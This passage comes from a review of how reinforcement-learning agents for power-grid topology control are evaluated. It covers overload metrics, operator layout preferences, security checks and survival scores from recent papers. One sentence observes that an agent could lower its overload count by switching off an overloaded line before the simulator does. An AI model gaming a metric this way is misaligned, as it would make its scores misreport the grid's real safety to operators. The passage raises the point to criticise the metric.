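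The other measure is more informative. At every step, it adds one point for each overloaded line and one for each line that the simulator has disconnected because of an overload. A line disconnected this way therefore continues to count, whereas the 2019 score gave it full marks. However, the paper's definition leaves out lines that the agent disconnects itself, so an agent could lower its count by switching off an overloaded line before the simulator does. A line at 101% of its limit also counts as much as one at 150%.

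Training agents to respect these limits was difficult. An agent trained with the limits did poorly even on the small 14-substation grid. It often exceeded them, and its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without any limits. The paper suggests that the agent may have had trouble learning to operate the grid at all.

*RL2Grid* also tracks the spare capacity on the lines and how far an agent moves the grid from its original layout. According to the paper, operators prefer to keep that layout under normal conditions. *RL2Grid* tests this preference with two simple rules that apply when every line is below 95% of its limit. Under one rule the agent does nothing, and under the other it gradually restores the original layout.

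| Grid and training method | Share of month survived, does nothing | Share of month survived, restores layout |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, PPO | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 14 substations, DQN | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 36 substations with attacks, PPO | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations with attacks, PPO | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On larger grids, the agents that restored the layout survived longer in all nine comparisons, sometimes by a small margin. Doing nothing worked better only on the small grid, though the paper's text emphasizes that result. On grids of a more realistic size, what operators prefer also seems to help agents survive.

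The paper calls for future test environments to check the loss of every single component instead of using a random opponent. It also criticizes how Grid2Op treats overloads, because real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect. It suggests penalizing overloads that the agent doesn't resolve, which would bring L2RPN closer to the American competition.

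### Other measures from 2025 and 2026

Of the recent evaluations, *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) most closely matches the list of operating practices. It describes a two-stage process in which operators first choose a layout and then plan the redispatching that is still needed. A layout scores well if few lines would be overloaded after any single failure, and it must not overload more lines in the intact grid than the original layout did. The method also counts disconnected lines, split substations and the changes needed to reach the layout. These three counts need no simulation, so the L2RPN organizers could have reported them for every entry with almost no extra effort.

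Other researchers build security into the agent. A variant of the agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* takes its ten most promising actions, simulates the loss of each line after each action, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action would leave some line overloaded after a failure, it compares them without failures instead. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a weaker safeguard that needs much less computation. It removes every layout in which a power plant or consumer depends on a single line. This prevents one line failure from directly cutting off a plant or consumer, but the failure could still overload the remaining lines.

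Two papers from 2026 measure how safely an agent survives. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* reports the share of time steps with at least one overloaded line and the share with a voltage outside its range. The first share is a rough estimate of how much of the time the grid is in the emergency state defined in EU rules, though it includes short overloads that an operator might be allowed to accept.

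*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports the peak line loading, the reason each scenario ended and how often a safety program blocked the agent's action. In 30 scenarios on the 14-substation grid, the average peak loading was 92% without the safety program and 89% with it. The L2RPN score would not directly reward this difference, which is small. Peak loading alone also doesn't show whether the grid could withstand a failure.

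Many researchers still measure little besides survival. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) reports the shares of scenarios and time steps that its agents completed. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* argues that operators must be able to audit an agent's recommendations, but it too uses survival to measure how well its agents run the grid.

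Survival alone can't distinguish between agents that all finish. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the new agent and a greedy agent both completed every step on the 14-substation grid and had almost identical rewards. The new agent made decisions six times faster, but this hardly matters to an operator, because even on the 36-substation grid the greedy agent took 184 milliseconds per decision, and a time step lasts five minutes.

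The competition's cost score is also still in use. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), a paper on finding training rewards automatically, uses it to choose between agents on 16 four-week scenarios. Longer scenarios make it easier for a blackout to be the cheaper outcome, because an agent can spend more on redispatching before the end. If agent A in the earlier example redispatched 100 MW for four weeks instead of one, the 56 minutes would become 3.7 hours.
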